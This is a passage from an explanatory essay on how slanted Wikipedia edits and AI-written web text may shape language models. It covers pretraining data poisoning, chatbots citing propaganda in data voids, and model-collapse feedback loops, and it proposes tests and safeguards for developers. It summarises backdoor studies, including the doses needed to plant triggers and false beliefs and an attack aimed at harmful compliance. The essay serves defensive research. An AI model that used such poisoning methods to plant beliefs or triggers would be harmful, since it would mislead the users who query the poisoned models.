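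Surprisingly, larger models did not need more planted documents, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

A model learns a trigger easily because nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. If the string appears in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, adding a billion unrelated pages doesn't change that pattern. The effect of adding passages that express an opinion, however, depends on what else the corpus contains on the subject. If a corpus contains 10,000 passages about how road charges affect trade, half of them favourable, adding 250 favourable passages raises the favourable share only from 50% to 51.2%.

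Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens, were enough to make models reliably produce gibberish. Graf and colleagues' smallest dose for their largest model was similar, at about 520,000 tokens. It raised the preference for a brand by 11 points, but most of that increase disappeared after instruction tuning. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and measurements.

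The same reasoning suggests that slanted edits matter more on obscure subjects. If a corpus has only 20 passages on Averton's road charge, half of them favourable, adding five more favourable ones would raise the favourable share to 60%. But a model may also learn little about a subject that appears so rarely, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Later training can weaken triggers too. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly reduced the effect. They did not test whether their triggers would still work after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

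Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using models of up to seven billion parameters and planted text that made up 0.1% of the training data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after instruction tuning and further training on people's preferences between answers. When given a trigger, models produced gibberish under one attack and repeated their hidden instructions under another. The third attack planted beliefs without any trigger. The fourth was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but ordinary safety training stopped it from working.

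The planted beliefs are the most relevant to slant because they could affect anyone who asks about the subject. They included product preferences and false claims, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. After all its training, one model told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California. *Layer of Truth* (2025) also reports that beliefs planted by additional training carried over to differently worded questions and, more weakly, to other languages.

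Zhang and colleagues' result seems more worrying than Graf and colleagues', because the beliefs lasted. But they too repeated a small set of questions and answers, 40 for each comparison, formatted as chats. They tested smaller doses only for the gibberish trigger, which still worked at 0.001%. A large, repetitive dose can therefore plant a lasting belief, but their study does not establish how small a dose would be enough.

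### Chatbots that look up propaganda

An edit can also influence a chatbot through retrieval, without changing the model. The best-known tests of this concern the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that some Wikipedia footnotes cite. According to Lawfare, the company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Many commentators took this as proof of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text to influence language models.

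*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, challenges that interpretation. Its researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that identified the claims as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeated them from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while noting that the claim was disputed or unverified.

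Those citations came in response to very specific questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had described. The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot's search finds nothing better than Pravda.

Later tests mostly fit this explanation. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) reports that 18% of 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

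The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects it chose because mainstream outlets had not covered them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that the models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, including answers that questioned the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 48% of Mistral's and 28% of Claude's stated it as fact. In one case, Mistral stated that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, while Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

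The high rate shows how badly chatbots can do when good sources are missing, but it doesn't measure how often users see such answers. Chatbots may do much better on subjects with better coverage. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NPR was more cautious about the AI summaries that appear above search results.

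Leading questions can also raise the rate. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian group. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without giving their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). A critic objects in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* that this only shows chatbots accepting the premises of leading questions about invented stories, not that anyone rigged the websites to deceive them. In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller, a co-author of the Demos report, distinguishes such manipulation of search results from attacks on training data.

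Data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible explanations. A propaganda network can invent a story precisely because no reliable outlet will have covered it, and according to the Harvard study, people sometimes create data voids on purpose. The argument about voids is more useful for identifying which subjects are at risk. It also suggests that publishing better information may help more than blocking sites. When GDI blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost disappeared from the results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claims did not clearly change.

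For Wikipedia, this suggests that a slanted edit would have the most influence through retrieval if the article were one of the few credible-looking sources on its subject. None of these audits tested that. A researcher could easily test it by asking a chatbot the same question many times, supplying the Averton article as it stood before the edit in half the trials and the edited version in the other half. If the answers differed between the two versions by more than they normally vary, the edit would be the cause.

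### A decisive test

Testing the effect through training would cost more, because researchers would have to train models on corpora that differ only in how certain articles frame their subjects. They could start with 500 Wikipedia articles on both obscure and famous subjects and prepare five versions of the corpus.

| Version | What happens to the 500 articles | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slanted towards one side, with a source for every sentence | To compare with version 2 |
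| 2 | Slanted towards the other side in the same way | To compare with version 1 |
| 3 | Left unchanged | To show the normal answers |
| 4 | Reworded by a language model with the balance kept the same | To separate slant from AI style |
| 5 | Left unchanged, with blunt claims planted many times elsewhere | To check that the test can detect an effect |

In version 1, the Averton article might keep the figure of eleven closed shops and omit the previous year's figure of twelve. Version 2 might keep both figures and omit the shopkeepers' complaints. The same language model should prepare both versions, in the same length and style. Experienced editors would then confirm that the footnotes support every sentence and that readers can recognise the slant. The rest of the corpus should be identical in versions 1 to 4. It should include other websites' copies of the original articles, because real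 models train on such copies too.

The researchers would train models from scratch on each version and give them all the same instruction tuning, since Graf and colleagues saw most of their effect disappear at that stage. They would need several models per version because the order of the training text can also change a model's answers. Five models per version would mean 25 training runs. Graf and colleagues trained each 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four servers, so a first experiment at that size would take nine or ten days on the same equipment.

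A model that small may be unable to retain much about obscure subjects, so finding no effect would not rule out an effect in commercial chatbots. Testing for one would require larger models, which only a few organisations can afford to train. Researchers could test the claim about dilution by keeping the 500 articles the same and adding more and more unrelated text to the corpus.

The questions should be neutral and open-ended, such as "What happened to Averton's shops after the road charge?" Some should be about road charges in general, to test whether the slant spreads beyond the edited articles. The researchers would publish the questions and scoring rules before training begins, and turn off web search when the models answer.

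People with different political views would score the answers without knowing which version a model had trained on. They would judge which side each answer favours. They would also check whether it includes particular facts, such as the twelve earlier closures, because an answer can sound balanced and still leave out a figure that would change its meaning.

To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of answers that mention a fact, the test would need about 1,600 independent answers for each version, at the usual statistical standards. Answers from the same model about the same article are not independent, so adding articles and training runs would help more than asking one model the same question again. Researchers can do all of this with offline copies, without putting a slanted sentence on Wikipedia.

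## When AI-written articles train the next models

The experiment outlined above would follow a slant through one round of training, but the process can repeat because people publish what models write. Suppose a chatbot has learned from the Averton article, and others like it, that road charges hurt shops. Editors use it to tidy articles about charges in fifty other towns, and it tilts each one slightly toward that view. A new model trained on those articles starts with the same tilt and may add to it when editors use it.

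### A simple model of the loop

Let a be the share of the corpus that AI has written, and b the slant that each model adds to what it learned. Let x be the distance between the slant of the corpus and the slant of human writing. A model trained on the corpus writes with a slant of x + b. The next corpus mixes this text with human text, whose distance is zero, so its own distance is a(x + b). The slant stops changing when

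x = a(x + b), which gives x = ab ÷ (1 − a)

| AI-written share (a) | Corpus after one round | Corpus after five rounds | Corpus settles at | Models' writing settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15b | 0.18b | 0.18b | 1.18b |
| 50% | 0.50b | 0.97b | b | 2b |
| 90% | 0.90b | 3.7b | 9b | 10b |

When AI text has a 15% share, the loop adds little to the slant that a single model introduces. At 90%, the loop multiplies that slant, but it takes seven rounds to get halfway to 9b. By one estimate, AI text made up about 15% of English Wikipedia's new articles and drafts in early 2026. Its share of the whole encyclopedia is probably much lower, since most of the content is older.

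Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved a more general version of this result in *Data Feedback Loops*. Suppose each round adds m examples from people and k from the latest model, and each model's bias is within δ of its training data's bias. Then the bias of the models' output stays within δ(m + k)/m of the human level, however many rounds there are. Since the AI share a is k/(m + k), this limit equals b/(1 − a), the last column of the table, with δ as b.

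### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that a and b stay fixed and that every model slants in the same direction. If some models lean left and others right, their slants partly cancel and the average b is small.

It also assumes that nobody corrects AI text before a developer copies it. If editors first removed half of the slant from that text, the slant of a corpus that was 50% AI-written would settle at b/3 instead of b, and the slant of one that was 90% AI-written would settle at about 0.8b instead of 9b. Human review therefore matters most when AI text is common, but that is also when volunteers have the least time for each article.

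People may also change how they write. In co-writing experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, participants moved towards the views in a biased assistant's suggestions. If human writers absorbed a tenth of the models' slant, the slant of the 50% corpus would settle at 1.2b.

The most serious failure would come from models that exaggerate what they learn. If each model increased the slant of its corpus by a fifth before adding b, the 50% corpus would settle at 1.25b, but with more than 83% AI text the slant would keep growing until it reached the end of the scale. Taori and Hashimoto show how exaggeration can happen, using the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the existing labels say "nurse", a program that always picks the likeliest label will label every new photograph "nurse", while one that picks labels at random in the existing proportions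 will keep the share at two-thirds. Similarly, a chatbot that always gives the most common view of road charges would drop a view that a third of its sources hold.

### Model collapse

Early research on the loop was mostly about quality. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for what happens when each model trains on the previous one's output. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and each later model drifts further from human writing.

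Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that whether errors build up when models train on AI-written text depends on whether the old data is kept. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training text, errors grew with every round. When the new stories were added to the originals, errors stayed level or fell. The original stories were a stand-in for human text, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them. The experiment did not measure slant.

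Keeping old text gives weaker protection against a consistent slant. Suppose that people write nothing new, and that each round adds as much AI text as there was human text at the start. Under the assumptions of the simple model, replacing the whole corpus each time would shift it by 10b after ten rounds. Keeping everything would shift it by

b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) ≈ 2b

The drift is much slower in this case, but it has no upper limit. Random errors tend to cancel out as the corpus grows, while shifts in one direction add up. To stop the drift, developers need a steady supply of new human text as well as the old.

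Researchers still disagree about how much AI text it takes to harm a model. The survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% AI text in the training data can stop a model from improving as that data grows. *Position* (2025), a critique of the collapse literature, argues that errors will probably stay bounded if data accumulate, and that the leading labs already hold plenty of human text. But that text can't cover events that happened after the labs collected it. For example, a model can only learn about a road charge introduced in 2026 from text written in 2026 or later.

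### Whether slant grows over generations

Experiments on slant have produced conflicting results. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 political articles divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. They then trained it repeatedly on its own continuations of those articles. Before this training, a classifier labelled 47% of GPT-2's continuations as right-leaning and only about 5% as left-leaning. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5%, and it rose further in later rounds.

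In one example, an article about Donald Trump's electoral dilemma over immigration had turned into praise of his character by the fourth round. By the tenth, most of the output was incoherent, so the classifier's labels for late rounds are less meaningful. In this first version of the study, keeping some human articles in the training text reversed the drift, but the published version, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the slant can keep growing even when the remedies prevent collapse.

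In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tweets by US senators, in five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing text, and followed the output for 20 generations. Strongly partisan mixtures on either side became more moderate. A moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one crossed to the left. These shifts would be consistent with the models drifting towards one point slightly left of centre. In that case b is not constant, because its size and direction depend on where the text starts. Another model judged the tweets' politics, so the result depends partly on where that model places the centre.

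In experiments on quality and diversity, Kovač and colleagues also trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia together. Only three of the 21 statistically significant influences on how the output changed crossed from one site to another. If slant behaves the same way, AI text in encyclopedias may affect a model's encyclopedia writing much more than AI text on social media, which may have little effect.

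*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which gave models a trait, such as pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and had each model write training documents for the next. The trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. In the others, it mostly faded or stayed the same. This is reassuring about runaway growth, but a drift of two points per round would stay below the 15-point threshold for seven rounds, and a slant that persists without growing still reaches readers.

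Traits did grow reliably under one kind of preference training, in which the researchers kept updating the same model to favour its own recent answers over the original model's. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented this. Repeatedly adjusting a chatbot using its own answers may therefore be riskier than training new models on AI-written web pages.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a social bias that developers could easily overlook. They repeatedly trained a small model on short professional biographies that it had completed itself, then measured how much its accuracy in identifying people's occupations differed between men and women. The gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while the score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. After five rounds, the gap had reached 19.4 and the knowledge score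 had fallen by about a quarter. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose at first but was almost back to its starting level by the fifth round.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models favour common ways of writing and thinking, that people absorb them, and that the next models learn from those people. The decline in extreme tweets fits this account, but tweets by US senators are a very narrow sample of a culture. None of these experiments followed a sourced, slanted encyclopedia article through several generations.

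### How much AI text is on the web

The best current estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026), is that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a plausible range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dating back to 2019. They ran an open version of the detector Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on the English ones. Almost nobody was publishing AI text before 2022, so they treated flags on older pages as false alarms. They used labelled AI text to estimate how much the detectors missed, then corrected for both kinds of error with a statistical model. The correction matters because the open version of Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the older English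 pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

AI text is unevenly spread:

| Group of pages, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Putting 24% into the formula gives a settled slant of about 0.3b. This figure is rough because the 24% is a share of pages rather than words, and it counts pages a model lightly edited the same as pages it wrote entirely. Developers also filter crawled pages before training, which may raise or lower the share.

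Wikipedia can take in AI text through its sources even when a person writes every sentence of an article. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. A town like Averton may have only one such newspaper, and if its reporter's chatbot left out the previous year's shop closures, a careful Wikipedia editor could repeat the omission. The audit did not check which articles Wikipedia cites. Wikipedia's roughly 30,000 references to French-language news sites made up largely of AI text are more direct evidence. Neither count measures how many of these sources are slanted.

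### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

A chatbot can also cite an AI-written encyclopedia without being retrained on it. In January 2026, GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, cited Grokipedia nine times when the Guardian asked it more than a dozen questions, according to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*. The subjects included Iran's political structures and the historian Richard Evans. Dataconomy adds that ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on subjects where the press had widely reported its errors, including HIV/AIDS and the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The risk may therefore be greater on obscure subjects.

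In a larger sample, the marketing firm Ahrefs found Grokipedia cited in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, according to a Verge story quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Google's AI tools, Perplexity and Microsoft's chatbot had begun to cite it too. The Verge still considered it a minor source overall.

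OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026) lists the episode in a database of AI incidents. But a citation doesn't show that an answer was wrong or slanted, or that any model had trained on Grokipedia. When chatbots cite Grokipedia, the loop can run in hours, since a person can paste the answer into a web page or a Wikipedia article the same day. The audit in which four AI judges rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia gives some reason to worry that such answers pass on a slant.

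### What developers can do

Developers cannot check every article, but they can reduce the amount of slanted text they use and keep the records needed to trace it later.

1. Prefer text that has survived review. By Carlini and colleagues' estimate, volunteers would catch most malicious edits if developers waited a day before using them. Ordinary quality filters are no substitute. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with the original comments, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant. Waiting makes the corpus less current. It also misses slant in articles that hardly anyone reads, where an edit can last a year without review. Counting how many people have viewed or edited the page since the change would be a better test than counting days.

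2. Compare snapshots. A developer can compare copies of Wikipedia from different years and have people read the contested articles that changed most. Huang and colleagues compared versions from each January from 2018 to 2025. After allowing for earlier trends in word use, they estimated that language models had influenced about 1% of the text in some subject areas. That method detects favourite words such as "crucial", so finding slant would require a different measure, such as counts of favourable and critical sentences. The comparison itself is cheap, but reading the results is not. It misses any slant that was already in the older copy.

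3. Record the revision used. The version numbers that researchers used to trace Ruwiki's changes are cheap to keep, since those for seven million articles would take up less than 100 megabytes. If editors later exposed a campaign, the developer could look up which slanted versions the model had trained on. The record would not cover copies of those articles on other websites, and it would not repair the model.

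4. Screen for AI text. On one test, the open Pangram detector caught 72% of English AI text. At that rate, and with false alarms on 4.5% of human pages, screening would cut the AI share of the English-only pages above from about 33% to 12.5%. It would also discard about 30 human pages for every 1,000 screened. At the study's speed of 30 texts a second, one copy of the detector would need more than ten years to screen the 9.97 billion documents in Dolma 3, though 1,000 copies could do it in four days. Screening misses slant that people wrote, and it works badly on AI edits to existing sentences. False alarms also cluster on particular websites, so a developer could lose most of a good source.

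5. Check contested topics against several sources and language editions. Such a comparison would have exposed Croatian Wikipedia's account of the Jasenovac camp. Differences between languages can also reach models. Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave more conservative answers in Polish than in Swedish, and attributed this partly to the training text. Checking 500 topics in four languages, at two hours each, would take 4,000 hours of skilled work. It would miss a slant that every edition shares, perhaps because editors translated the same article.

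6. Test the finished model. Developers need to test for slant directly, because Proskurina and colleagues found that bias could rise while a standard measure of text prediction improved. Running the same neutral questions on each new model costs little compared with training it. The test will miss subjects it doesn't cover, and an AI grader may share the model's slant. A bad result does not reveal which documents caused the problem either.

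Developers have reported taking only some of these steps. The papers on LLaMA and Olmo 3 give the dates of the models' Wikipedia copies, which partly completes the third step. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers added a hidden mark to the company's online translations so that their translation system would not learn from its own output. The mark is more reliable than guessing who wrote a text, but it identifies only Google's output.

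Developers have described testing more fully than any other step. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses Anthropic's 2025 method, which compares a model's answers to paired political requests across 60 categories and nine types of task. OpenAI has used GPT-5 Thinking to grade ChatGPT's answers for five kinds of political bias, according to *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Both tests focus on political questions, so they could easily miss what a model has learned about shops in Averton. There seems to be no published account of a developer comparing Wikipedia snapshots or language editions to look for slant.
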